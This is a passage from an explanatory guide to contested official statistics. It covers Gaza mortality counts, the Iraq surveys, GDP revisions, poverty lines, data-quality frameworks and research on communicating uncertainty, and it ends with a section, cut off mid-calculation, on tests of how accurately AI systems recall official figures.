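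Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, use a reporting rate, which avoids the ambiguity:

true deaths = reported deaths ÷ reporting rate

The survey estimated about 75,200 deaths when the ministry had recorded 49,090, which implies a reporting rate of 0.653. Applying that rate to the December 2026 toll of 74,812 would not give a sound estimate. The result, about 114,600 deaths, assumes that the ministry still misses the same share, but it has kept adding earlier deaths and nobody has measured its current reporting rate.

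### The UN's change of source in May 2024

The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) relays casualty figures for Gaza that it has not verified. In early 2024 it took the total from the Ministry of Health but the numbers of women and children from the Government Media Office, another Hamas-run body. In May it switched to the ministry for both. The table compares OCHA's *Hostilities in the Gaza Strip and Israel* (2024) for 6 May with the edition published two days later.

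| | 6 May 2024 | 8 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | 34,735 | 34,844 |
| Women | More than 9,500 | 4,959 |
| Children | More than 14,500 | 7,797 |
| Men | Not given | 10,006 |
| Older people | Not given | 1,924 |
| Deaths in the breakdown | All reported deaths | 24,686 identified by 30 April |
| Producer of the breakdown | Government Media Office | Ministry of Health |

The combined figure for women and children fell by 47%, while the total rose by 109. Three days later, FDD, an American think tank, welcomed the change in *UN Halves Its Estimate of Women and Children Killed in Gaza* (2024) as a possible sign that the UN had recognised a lack of evidence for the higher figures. FDD explained that the two breakdowns came from different bodies. But LatestLY carried a news agency report that attributed both to the health ministry, so its readers would have thought that the ministry had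 halved its own figure.

UN deputy spokesman Farhan Haq was asked whether the UN had halved the number and replied, "It's not quite the case." He explained that the total had not changed, but the UN was now giving a breakdown only for people whom the ministry had fully identified. About 10,000 deaths were therefore in the total but not in the breakdown. OCHA stated on its 8 May graphic that the breakdown covered 24,686 identified people, but did not explain that the producer had changed. OCHA (2024) added that explanation to its 13 May edition, marking it as an addition made after publication, and repeated it in its *Reported impact snapshot* (2024) at the end of the month.

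Haq was right about the total, but the critics had good reason to doubt the old breakdown. For it to be correct, more than 11,000 women and children would have to be among the unidentified dead, who numbered only about 10,000. The old figure for women may have included older women, whom the new breakdown lists under older people. But even if all 1,924 older people were women, more than nine in ten of the unidentified dead would still have to be women or children. The Washington Institute reached a similar conclusion from the ministry's hospital records, in which women and children made up less than 60% of deaths.

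The later survey also supports the ministry's breakdown over the Media Office's. Women aged 18 to 64 and children made up 52% of the violent deaths that Spagat and colleagues estimated, and 52% of the people the ministry had identified by the end of April 2024. The Media Office's figures imply 69%.

UN bodies continued to give different percentages. Haq said about 52% of the dead were women and children. The WHO spokesman in Geneva said 60%, which matches the ministry's data only if older people are included. On 15 May, a week after OCHA's change, UNICEF's *State of Palestine Humanitarian Situation Report No. 25* (2024) gave "up to 70 per cent", with 9,200 women and 14,100 children, and credited these figures to the Ministry of Health. Earlier in the year, according to the Washington Institute, OCHA had briefly attributed its figure for women to UN Women, which cited OCHA. Both agencies were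 relaying the Government Media Office's figure, but someone who found it on both websites could easily have taken this for independent confirmation.

### Objections to the ministry's data, and the replies

The most general objection is that Hamas benefits from a high death toll and controls the ministry. Andrew Fox made a detailed case against the data in a 2024 report for the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank. The Washington Institute objected more narrowly that in April 2024 the ministry relabelled deaths from media reports as "unidentified", a term that suggests bodies waiting in morgues, when in many cases it had no body. It also found that 17.1% of the supposedly identified deaths lacked a valid ID number or another key detail.

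Defenders of the ministry's data cite its past accuracy and the published names. Haq said the ministry's figures had proved generally accurate in past wars, when the UN made its own counts. Michael Spagat, who led the household survey, told DW that outsiders can easily verify a list of names with ID numbers, ages and sexes. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues cite three studies that found no evidence of systematic over-reporting.

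Some replies are weaker than others. DW reported that a comparison with obituaries found no extra names on the ministry's lists, but such a comparison is much better at finding missing names than false ones, because a real victim may have no obituary. Publishing names also does not resolve the objection about media reports, because the deaths counted from those reports had no names attached.

The household survey provides a better answer because it does not depend on the ministry's records. If nothing else biased the survey, the ministry's figure of 49,090 could be too high only if households invented more than a third of the violent deaths they reported, which is hard to believe. The ministry's lists can still contain errors, including people who died of natural causes, even if the total is too low. The Washington Institute's criticisms of the records are therefore compatible with the finding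 of an undercount.

Israeli officials have disputed the composition of the toll more than its size. In May 2024, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that the military had killed 14,000 combatants and about 16,000 civilians. He gave no documentation, but his total of about 30,000 was only about a seventh below the ministry's 35,000. In January 2026, Israeli media reported that the military accepted the ministry's total of about 70,000 deaths. A military spokesman responded that the published details did not reflect official data, but gave no other total. An analyst can cite the media reports, but not as an official Israeli figure. Neither the ministry's count nor the survey shows how many of the dead were fighters. The survey's 32,900 men aged 18 to 64 include both fighters and civilians.

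### Two surveys of Iraq that disagreed fourfold

Household surveys do not always agree this well with other evidence. Two of them estimated violent deaths in Iraq from the American-led invasion in March 2003 to mid-2006. The Iraq Family Health Survey, which Iraqi ministries conducted with the WHO, estimated 151,000, with a 95% uncertainty range of 104,000 to 223,000. A team led by Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University estimated 601,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 426,000 to 794,000. The ranges are far from overlapping, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

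Burnham's interviewers visited 1,849 households in 47 places, while the government survey reached 9,345 households in nearly a thousand. With so few places, a few unusually violent ones can have a large effect on the estimate. Burnham's teams also chose their starting points from residential streets that crossed main roads. Critics, including Spagat, argued that people living there were more exposed to car bombs and shootings. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to disclose basic information about how his team conducted the survey.

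The lower estimate also had weaknesses. Violence kept interviewers from reaching about a tenth of the selected places, and the researchers filled the gap partly with data from press reports. The interviewers worked for the government, so some families may have been afraid to tell them about a killing. The researchers raised their estimate to allow for unreported deaths, but they had to assume how many there were. Most later reviewers have considered 151,000 more credible than 601,000, though the true number may be higher than 151,000.

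Spagat and colleagues surveyed 200 places in Gaza, more than four times as many as Burnham's survey covered in Iraq, and published their data and code so others can rerun the calculations. They can also compare their results with the ministry's list of names, which nobody had for Iraq. But their confidence interval, like those from the Iraq surveys, covers only sampling error, and they advise readers to treat 63,600 to 86,800 deaths as an indicative range.

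## What the four disputes have in common, and how analysts handle them

In all four disputes, a producer had to fill a gap in the records or choose a convention, and the published figure depends on how it did so.

| Dispute | Main reason the figures diverge | Who disputes them | Has later evidence settled it? | Easiest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population of Papua New Guinea | No complete register and no trusted recent census, so producers projected or modelled the total | The prime minister and outside analysts rejected the leaked estimate; others doubt the censuses | No, because the 2024 census may also have missed people | Taking the lower census total as a fall in population |
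| GDP of the United States and India | Late data in the United States; new sources and methods in India | In India, a former chief economic adviser and other critics of the official method | Largely for past American quarters, only partly for India | Calculating growth from two vintages or two base years |
| Extreme poverty in India | A higher poverty line and a redesigned survey | Economists who doubt that the surveys are comparable | No, the size of the fall since 2011–12 is still uncertain | Comparing rates that use different lines |
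| Deaths in Gaza | The ministry counts deaths it has recorded, while researchers estimate the total | Critics who think the count too high, and researchers who find it too low | Mostly on whether the total was too high, but not on how many of the dead were fighters | Calling an estimate "41% higher" when the count missed 41% of deaths |

In each dispute, an analyst can ask whether both figures could be right. India's poverty rates of 2.3% and 5.3% could both be right because they use different poverty lines. So could the two totals for Gaza up to January 2025, since one is a count of recorded deaths and the other an estimate of all violent deaths. In both cases, the analyst's main task is to pick the definition that fits the question. Papua New Guinea's population, however, cannot have fallen from 11.8 million in 2021 to 10.2 million in 2024 without a catastrophe, and none has been reported.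 At least one of those figures is wrong, and the analyst has to weigh the evidence for each.

The disputes also show that a source's motive is a poor guide to the direction of its error. Hamas has an obvious interest in reporting a high death toll, yet the best evidence indicates that the ministry's count was too low. A motive is a good reason to check a figure, but the check has to use evidence that the interested party did not supply.

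### From a question to a traceable figure

An analyst can handle a contested figure in six steps: define the indicator, find the producer, record the vintage, look for series breaks, judge the method and the producer's independence, and test whether the choice of figure changes the conclusion. Following this order saves work because an early step often resolves the disagreement.

An analyst who searches before defining the indicator is likely to accept whatever definition comes with the first figure. "Poverty in India" is too vague a definition, but "the share of Indians who consumed less than $3.00 a day, at 2021 PPP, in 2022–23" matches only one World Bank figure in any given vintage and rules out the 2.3% figure.

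The analyst then follows the citations back to the body that collected or calculated the figure. This can reveal that two seemingly independent sources are the same one, as when two UN agencies cited each other for the number of women killed in Gaza, or that an international organisation has replaced the national figure with its own. The IMF's *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2026), a guidance note for staff who review member countries' economies, tells them to distinguish official statistics, other sources and staff estimates in their tables. If they have estimated past data, they must explain why they did not use the official figures. The note also encourages them to describe their method when a key estimate differs significantly from the published national one. An analyst who copies a number from an IMF table should therefore read the source line and the data annex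 before calling it the country's official figure.

### Archives of past vintages

Analysts can record the vintage by writing down the release date and saving a copy. Finding an old vintage later is harder, because most statistical websites show only the current one. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, one of the US central bank's regional banks, runs an archive for this purpose called *ALFRED*. The bank's main database, FRED, gives the latest value of each series, while ALFRED stores the dates on which each value was current. For example, BLS reported in February 1990 that the unemployment rate for January was 5.3%, then revised it to 5.4% in March 1996. ALFRED holds both values.

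The figure an analyst needs depends on the question. The revised 5.4% is better for studying the labour market of 1990, but the original 5.3% is better for judging a decision made in February 1990, when nobody had the revised figure. The FRED Blog's *ALFRED at 15* argues for keeping superseded figures because they show what people knew at the time. The distinction matters most when revisions are large, as when the change of base year removed India's 2024–25 slowdown from the official series.

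FRED and ALFRED share the same web addresses for automated requests. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED versus ALFRED* explains that a request returns today's vintage unless the user sets two options, the start and end of the period in which the values were current. A program that leaves them at the default can return different numbers next year than those in the report it was written for. Setting both options to the report's date avoids this. But ALFRED archives only series that are in FRED, so analysts who work with other data still need to keep their own copies.

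### Series breaks

If the definition or method changed during the period, the analyst should look for a back series, such as the one MoSPI plans for India's GDP. The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) requires producers of official statistics to announce such changes in advance, explain their nature and extent, and provide a consistent back series where possible.

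Without a back series, analysts sometimes link the two series themselves, using a year that appears in both:

linked value = old value × (new value in the shared year ÷ old value in the shared year)

The result depends on the year they choose. India's new nominal GDP is 2.9% below the old figure for 2022–23 and 3.8% below it for 2024–25. Linking at the earlier year means multiplying all older values by 0.971, while linking at the later year means multiplying them by 0.962, so the two estimates for 2011–12 would differ by about 1%.

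Linking also leaves every growth rate before the shared year unchanged, because it multiplies all the old values by the same number. It removes the false jump between the series, but it cannot correct errors in the old one, so a linked series cannot show whether India overstated its growth between 2011 and 2017.

### Judging the method and the producer's independence

Analysts need to judge a producer's methods separately from its independence, because both independent producers and those that answer to a government can use good or poor methods. The UN's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, which the Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, mainly concern independence and openness. Under the second of the ten principles, statistical agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds. The third requires them to disclose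 their sources and methods, and the fourth entitles them to comment when people misuse their figures.

Analysts can use these principles to assess an unfamiliar producer by asking who decides the method, whether outsiders can read it, and whether the agency has ever publicly corrected a minister. But the resolution sets no penalty for a government that ignores it, so formal acceptance is weaker evidence of independence than how a government treats its statisticians. The dismissal of the American labour statistics commissioner in 2025 gave analysts a reason to watch later jobs figures more closely, though it cast no doubt on the figures BLS had already compiled.

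The 2003 version of the IMF's *Data Quality Assessment Framework* covers methods in more detail. It begins with prerequisites such as adequate staff and a legal mandate to collect data and then divides quality into five dimensions. The table gives an example of what assessors look for in each.

| Dimension | Example of what assessors check |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Whether the public knows which officials see figures before release |
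| Methodological soundness | Whether definitions follow international standards |
| Accuracy and reliability | Whether the agency investigates discrepancies and studies its revisions |
| Serviceability | Whether it marks preliminary figures and keeps series consistent over time |
| Accessibility | Whether it publishes documentation on sources and techniques |

IMF teams used the framework to write reports on individual countries after about two weeks of discussions with officials. By August 2006 they had published about 100, including one on India. The India report describes the statistical system of its time, so readers can learn little from it about India's GDP methods in 2026.

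The IMF's grades from A to D measure whether a country's data are adequate for the IMF's own analysis, not whether the country follows best practice. Staff answer a questionnaire about each area of statistics, and a template takes the median answer as the area's grade. Staff can override that grade if they explain why. The IMF gives the example of two countries that have both used the same GDP base year for more than ten years. If one economy's structure has hardly changed, staff may rate its data broadly adequate. For a fast-changing emerging economy, they may conclude that the old base year hampers their work. India's C, given partly because of its old base year, fits this pattern. According to Scroll.in's *India’s GDP, other national accounts data given ‘C’ grade by IMF*, the IMF found the data frequent and timely enough.

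A poor grade from the IMF is more informative than a good one. Under an earlier version of the system, more than 85% of country teams rated the data adequate or broadly adequate, and the IMF's internal evaluators concluded that these ratings were too generous. One reason was that staff worried about their relationship with the country's authorities. The IMF redesigned the assessment partly in response, but staff still have that incentive to be generous.

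British official statistics carry labels that make part of the judgement easier. "Accredited official statistics" have passed an independent review by the Office for Statistics Regulation. (The law calls them "National Statistics", a name that still appears in older documents.) Plain "official statistics" lack this accreditation, though the government departments and other listed bodies that produce them must follow the same standards. "Official statistics in development" is a temporary label for statistics that a producer is still testing with users. The regulator can withdraw accreditation, and the producer must then alert users.

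An accreditation label means the producer's practices meet the standards, but a particular estimate can still be far from the truth, especially if few people answered the survey. The label can also change after someone has copied the figure. An analyst who found a number in a briefing from two years ago should check its current status on the producer's page.

The UN principles give statistical agencies a right to comment on misuse of statistics. The UK regulator's rules go further and require British producers to challenge notable misuse or raise it with the regulator. These published corrections can be the quickest way for an analyst to find out how people misread a figure.

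### Testing whether the choice matters

Before spending days on a dispute, an analyst can calculate how large the difference would have to be to change the decision. Suppose an aid agency offers cheaper loans to countries with GDP per head below $3,000, and Papua New Guinea's GDP is $32.5 billion. The break-even population is

32.5 billion ÷ 3,000 ≈ 10.8 million

The country qualifies for the loan if its population is above the break-even figure. The census implies about 10.5 million people in 2025 and the WorldPop estimate about 13.1 million, so whether the country qualifies depends on which estimate the agency uses. If the threshold were $4,000, the break-even population would be 8.1 million. Every published estimate is well above that, so the country would qualify whichever one the agency used, and the analyst could simply report that.

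An error in a total can also cancel out. If a government divides a fixed budget among regions by population, and the census missed the same proportion of people everywhere, each region still receives the right share. An uneven undercount makes the shares wrong. The Highlands have 35.6% of the population in Papua New Guinea's census but 38.8% in the WorldPop estimate. For every billion kina divided this way, the Highlands would receive about 32 million less under the census than under the WorldPop estimate. For a regional budget, this gap in population share matters more than the larger disagreement about the national total.

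When the conclusion does depend on the choice, the analyst should report both results and the break-even value. The person making the decision can then see how wrong the preferred figure would have to be to change the decision.

### Manski's argument against single numbers

Few producers make this kind of test easy, because most publish a single headline number. Manski (2015), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics*, argued that this misleads users. Some assume that the figure has no error, while others know that it must have some but have to guess how much, and may guess far too high or too low. Both groups are left to judge the error themselves, although the agency knows more about it than they do.

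One estimate showed British unemployment falling by 119,000 in the year to early 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 96,000. The fall could therefore plausibly have been as small as 23,000 or as large as 215,000. A headline that gives only the 119,000 makes it seem that statisticians know the size of the change, when they can be reasonably confident only that unemployment fell.

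Agencies can calculate sampling error from established theory. Manski recognised that other errors, such as those from people who did not respond, are harder to measure. The disputes support him, since the sampling error in India's poverty rate and the interval around Papua New Guinea's modelled population were both tiny compared with the other doubts about those figures. Publishing such an interval without explaining what it leaves out could make false certainty worse, because readers may take it for the full range of doubt.

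Charles Manski distinguished transitory, permanent and conceptual uncertainty, which call for different treatment. BEA can give a range for future revisions to American GDP because it has decades of past revisions to measure. It is much harder to give a range for a gap in a death register, and no statistical formula can produce one for the choice of a poverty line. For the poverty line, a table of results for several lines is less misleading than an interval, because the disagreement is about which question to ask.

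### Whether ranges reduce trust

The usual objection to reporting uncertainty is that readers dislike it, ranges confuse them, and an agency that admits doubt will lose their trust. Some evidence supports this. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which between 8% and 20% of participants took range estimates as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence, while between 25% and 49% took them as a sign of honesty and competence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust in the information, while more educated women generally wanted to see it.

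Larger experiments have since measured the effect. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Participants read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. In the first experiment, one group saw only the estimate of 1,484,000. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. All three groups then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

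Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics. Their first study covered 10,519 people in 12 countries, and their second covered 2,309 people in Britain. The table gives the change in trust compared with the group that saw no uncertainty, in standard deviations:

effect size = (average trust with uncertainty − average trust without it) ÷ standard deviation

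| Experiment | Range: trust in number | Verbal caveat: trust in number | Range: trust in source | Verbal caveat: trust in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments combined | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | Not significant | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | Not significant | −0.25 | Not significant | Not significant |

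On the participants' seven-point scale, an effect of −0.15 is about a fifth of a point, and −0.55 is about three-quarters of a point. Ranges therefore reduce trust in the number very little, and trust in its source hardly at all. A vague caveat reduces trust more, probably because readers learn that something may be wrong but not how much.

van der Bles and colleagues also tested real news readers. In October 2019, the BBC News website randomly showed visitors different versions of an article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. One version gave the rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers of that version thought the figure less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The readers who took part already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of 7 on average, so the result may not apply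 to a hostile audience.

The fourth online experiment concerned migration to Britain, so its figure was closer to a contested one. People who disliked immigration trusted the official number less than others did, but adding a range did not widen the gap. Only the explicit verbal caveat significantly reduced trust, by 0.42 standard deviations.

The results do not show that readers understand ranges well. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, or made the wording correspondingly weaker or stronger, readers' perceptions of uncertainty did not change significantly. In the British study by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range of 439 to 698 daily deaths considered the figure no less certain than people who saw only the estimate of 555 did. If readers barely notice a range, it will not inform them, even though it will not damage their trust. An analyst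 should therefore explain in words what the range implies, for instance that unemployment may hardly have fallen.

How uncertainty was expressed also mattered. Adding only "estimated" or "around" did not make readers more aware of uncertainty, although official releases and news reports routinely use such words. In one of the online experiments, giving a range significantly reduced trust only when the central estimate was left out. The UK code allows producers to convey uncertainty through qualifying words, numbers or graphics, and seems to treat the three as interchangeable, which these findings call into question.

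The evidence is not entirely consistent. Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 experiment in which a range for future deaths reduced general trust in scientists, and a study of British GDP in which a warning about likely revisions had no effect on trust in the source. In their own experiments, they found no case where admitting uncertainty increased trust. Preventing bad decisions is therefore a better argument for ranges than increasing trust. A slight loss of trust in an uncertain number is not necessarily harmful, since readers who learn that a figure is imprecise should rely on it a little less.

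Both teams tested members of the public with one figure and one range. A minister who receives two figures from two official bodies has a different problem, because the doubt is about the quality of the evidence and the choice of definition. Van der Bles and colleagues call this indirect uncertainty and left it for future research. Their results are good reason to reject the claim that numerical ranges destroy trust, but they cannot show how best to present a dispute like the one over Papua New Guinea's population.

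### When to prefer an independent estimate

Under the UK code, public bodies, including ministers and their advisers, should use the latest and most reliable official statistics where possible. The latest figure may not be the most reliable, since early GDP estimates rest on the least data. Even so, official statistics are a sensible default because their producers usually publish on a schedule, repeat the same measurement for years and have legal powers to collect data. An independent study needs more than a sophisticated method to outweigh these advantages. The two household surveys of Iraq both used samples and published intervals, yet their estimates differed fourfold.

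The case for an independent estimate is strongest when the official producer is known to miss part of what the analyst wants to measure, and the study measures that part without the producer's records. It also helps if outsiders can rerun the calculation and other work supports the result. The Gaza Mortality Survey meets these conditions for violent deaths up to January 2025, so an analyst who wants the best estimate of the total for that period should prefer it to the ministry's count. Subramanian's estimate of Indian growth is weaker, because it assumes that GDP kept its old relationship with indicators such as electricity use. An analyst could cite it as a reason to doubt the official rate for the years it covers, but would have trouble justifying 4.5% as a replacement.

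The best source also depends on the analyst's purpose. Independent studies are often best for estimating a level at one point in time, while an official series is usually better for following changes, provided its coverage stays about the same. The Gaza survey cannot show how many people died last month. The ministry can report the deaths it recorded last month, although some will have happened earlier. An analyst can reasonably use the survey for the level and the ministry's count for recent additions if they keep the two figures separate. Adding them would mix an estimate of all violent deaths with a count of recorded ones.

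An analyst who replaces an official figure should follow the IMF's rule for its own staff: label the replacement, explain why the official data were inadequate, and describe the method. Otherwise readers may think the government published the number. The analyst should also give the official figure, because others in the discussion will be using it.

Sometimes the law determines which figure the government must use. American Social Security payments rise each year with a consumer price index for wage earners, although BLS also calculates a research index for older people. In 1999, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Census Act did not allow the government to use statistical sampling to calculate the state populations that determine seats in the House of Representatives. Supporters of sampling had argued that it would correct for people the census missed. The ruling concerned what the statute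 permitted, so evidence that sampling was more accurate could not have changed the figure the government had to use.

In such cases the analyst should calculate the payment or allocation with the required figure, and say that a rule requires it. The analyst can still use the better estimate in the same briefing to show who gains or loses from the rule, and by how much. If a grant formula uses a census that missed people in remote areas, the official population determines what those areas receive, but the clinics there still have to serve everyone who comes. A ministry needs the more realistic number to plan staff and supplies, even though it cannot use that number in the formula.

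## Tests of AI systems asked for official figures

Since 2025, researchers have found AI systems inventing numbers, reporting figures that had already been revised, giving figures for the wrong indicator, and answering the same question differently each time. Failure rates depend on the country, the indicator, and whether the system relied on recall, searched the web or queried a database. Companies also replace their models so quickly that few people may still use a tested system a year later.

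### Recall of American economic data

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, tested how well a language model knows American economic history without looking anything up. They used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024 that Anthropic has since replaced several times. For each quarter from the 1940s onwards, they asked it for the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation, growth in real GDP and growth in industrial production. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers, because language models choose their words partly at random. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, calculated as

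typical error = √(average of (model's figure − published figure)²)

| Decade | Unemployment rate | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

For the 2010s, the model's unemployment rates were typically within a tenth of a percentage point of the published ones. Its GDP growth rates were off by about a point, which is similar to the average revision between BEA's advance estimate and its latest one. The model tracked recessions and recoveries but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. Its errors were larger for earlier decades, possibly because it learned from less text about them, but the economy was also more volatile then, which makes any rough guess less accurate.

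Accuracy also fell for the most recent data. Errors for most indicators roughly doubled over the year before April 2024, when the model's training data ended, probably because books and research papers about those months did not exist yet. The model gave forecasts for later quarters, through 2027. The researchers had instructed it always to answer, so this does not show what it would have done without that instruction.

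Individual answers were less reliable than the averages in the table. For a given quarter, the ten GDP answers had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so two people who asked the same question could easily get growth rates a point apart. Lowering a setting called temperature makes a model's output less random, but when Crane and colleagues set it to zero, the standard deviation fell only from 0.79 to 0.76.

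### First and revised GDP blended together

Crane and colleagues asked separately for the first published estimate of GDP growth and for the fully revised one. They then calculated which mixture of the two published series came closest to the model's answers for 1980 to 2019:

answer when asked for the revised figure ≈ 0.59 × revised + 0.41 × first

answer when asked for the first figure ≈ 0.66 × first + 0.34 × revised

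A model with perfect recall would have put all the weight on the figure it was asked for. American growth in the second quarter of 2025 shows what blending could do. BEA first put it at 3.0% and now puts it at 4.0%. A model that recalled that quarter with the same weights would give the revised rate as

0.59 × 4.0 + 0.41 × 3.0 ≈ 3.6%

BEA has published four estimates for the quarter, and none was 3.6%. The figure would still look plausible to anyone who knew roughly how fast the economy was growing.

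The likely cause is that much of a model's training text has no clear date. A newspaper article from July and an economics paper from ten years later can both report the economy's growth that spring, but they will give different vintages of the figure. If neither text shows when it was written, the model cannot learn which figure is the revised one. News coverage also concentrates on first estimates, since few reporters return to a quarter when BEA revises it years later. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.55 points for first estimates but 1.07 for revised ones, which are the figures an economic historian would usually want.

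The calculation does not prove that any single answer was a blend, because the researchers averaged ten answers. A model that gave the first estimate four times and the revised one six times would have produced much the same weights. A model that only vaguely associated a quarter with strong growth would also match both series to some extent. But the weight on first estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.66 when the researchers asked for them, which suggests that the model could partly distinguish the vintages. Whether an answer is a blend or the wrong vintage makes little difference to someone who asks only once.

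Models can also get release dates wrong when an analyst asks them to reconstruct what officials knew in the past. Sonnet 3.5 often dated the release of past figures accurately, but it was sometimes off by a few days. On a typical day, there was a good chance that it would treat at least one unpublished figure among the main indicators as already available.

### Newer models and less documented countries

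*Total Recall?* tested a single model on one of the most written-about economies in the world. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on Nigeria, Britain and the United States. They included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, which were among the strongest available in 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. None could search the web. The researchers asked the same 100 questions about each country, mostly on population and health, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria.

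The three strongest models answered 66% to 79% of the English questions about Britain and the United States correctly, but only 28% or 29% of those about Nigeria. Even the lower rates overstate the models' knowledge of Nigerian statistics, because eleven of the Nigerian questions were about the statistical system itself, such as what the initials of the population commission stand for. Across the five languages, all eight models averaged 59.8% on those eleven questions and 8.6% on the 81 questions drawn from the country's 2024 health survey.

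The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5 questions in English about all 54 African countries. It answered 98% of the questions about politics correctly but only 26% of the 5,358 about statistics. Afolabi and colleagues think it did worse on statistics because the figures, though public, sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from continuous prose. A capital city appears in thousands of sentences, whereas a fertility rate may appear in one table.

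The researchers argue that outdated training data cannot explain the gap, because the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census than on the 2024 survey. This is weak evidence, since only three questions drew on that census. The comparison between countries may also exaggerate the gap somewhat. Nigerian experts took the Nigerian answers from official reports, but an AI research assistant found the British and American answers online before people checked them. This may have favoured figures that are easy to find online, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points or more in the strongest models.

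When questions about Nigeria were asked in Yorùbá instead of English, the eight models' average accuracy fell from 20% to 11%. Letting the models answer the Yorùbá questions in English raised accuracy by only about two points, so the difficulty was not mainly in writing the answer in Yorùbá.

### Twenty-five requests for the same table

Tebrake and colleagues at the IMF asked ChatGPT for a table of G7 growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest *World Economic Outlook*, according to the prompt quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. They entered the prompt ten times in one conversation, ten times in separate conversations and five times in a conversation where they had loaded the report itself. ChatGPT was correct 34% of the time in the single conversation, 17% in the separate ones and only 14% with the report loaded.

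These percentages probably refer to individual growth rates, since 34% of ten tables is not a whole number of tables. Each table has 56 rates, for seven countries over eight years, so the five attempts with the report loaded would have produced 280 rates, about 39 of them correct. But these rates are not independent, because ChatGPT could have misread the report at the start of a conversation and repeated the mistake in every later table. The difference between 17% and 14% is therefore no evidence that loading the report made the answers less accurate, although it plainly did not solve the problem. The better result in the single conversation could also come from ChatGPT producing one good table and then copying it.

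This kind of scoring counts an outdated figure and an invented one as equally wrong. The IMF has put Canada's growth in 2024 at 1.3%, 1.6% and 2.0% in successive tables. When the October 2025 edition was the latest, the correct answer was 1.6%. A chatbot that gave 1.3% from an older edition would have scored the same as one that made up 5%. An analyst would want to know which had happened, because asking for a specific edition might stop a chatbot from using an old figure but would not stop it from inventing one.

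The IMF's example about government debt has the same problem. Tebrake showed a debt figure of 117.1 from a chatbot. The October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* gave 123.256 for gross debt, which is everything a government owes, and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts financial assets such as deposits. The chatbot's figure is 5% below the first and 20% above the second. It could be an older estimate of gross debt, a blend or an invention, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone. A user who asked only for "debt" also could not have known from it that the IMF publishes two measures so far apart.

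The IMF has an interest in these results because it uses them to promote its own tool, StatGPT, which takes its figures from official databases. Tebrake and colleagues say that StatGPT retrieves the exact published figure "every time". Because of that interest, both systems should be tested independently, but ChatGPT's errors can't be dismissed on those grounds, since anyone can enter the same prompt and check the table. OpenAI has replaced the models that ChatGPT used when the IMF published the results in March 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of how ChatGPT would perform now.

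### British growth in 1973

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes an independent test that shows more clearly where wrong figures come from, because it records the numbers each system gave. On 4 and 5 June 2025, two British data scientists asked roughly a dozen systems for the quarterly change in UK GDP in 1973. They treated the current figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) as correct. The table gives a selection of the answers, in per cent.

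| System | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, current vintage | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Google Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Microsoft Copilot, second attempt | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, first attempt | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Summary above Google's search results | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 or 5.8 | 3.7 or 13.2 |
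| Llama 3.1 without web access, first attempt | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 without web access, second attempt | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.9 |

ChatGPT cited an ONS page whose data ended in 2018, and that page gives exactly the figures in the table. The ONS later revised the first two quarters by a tenth of a point each but left the old page online, at an address almost identical to the current one. The Market Research Society suspects that Copilot's first answer also came from a superseded page. In both cases the system retrieved a genuine figure, and a label with the release date would have revealed the problem.

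Google's search summary looks much further off, but at least part of it may be a correct answer to a different question. The ONS's four quarterly changes add up to growth over the whole year of

1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 ≈ 1.037

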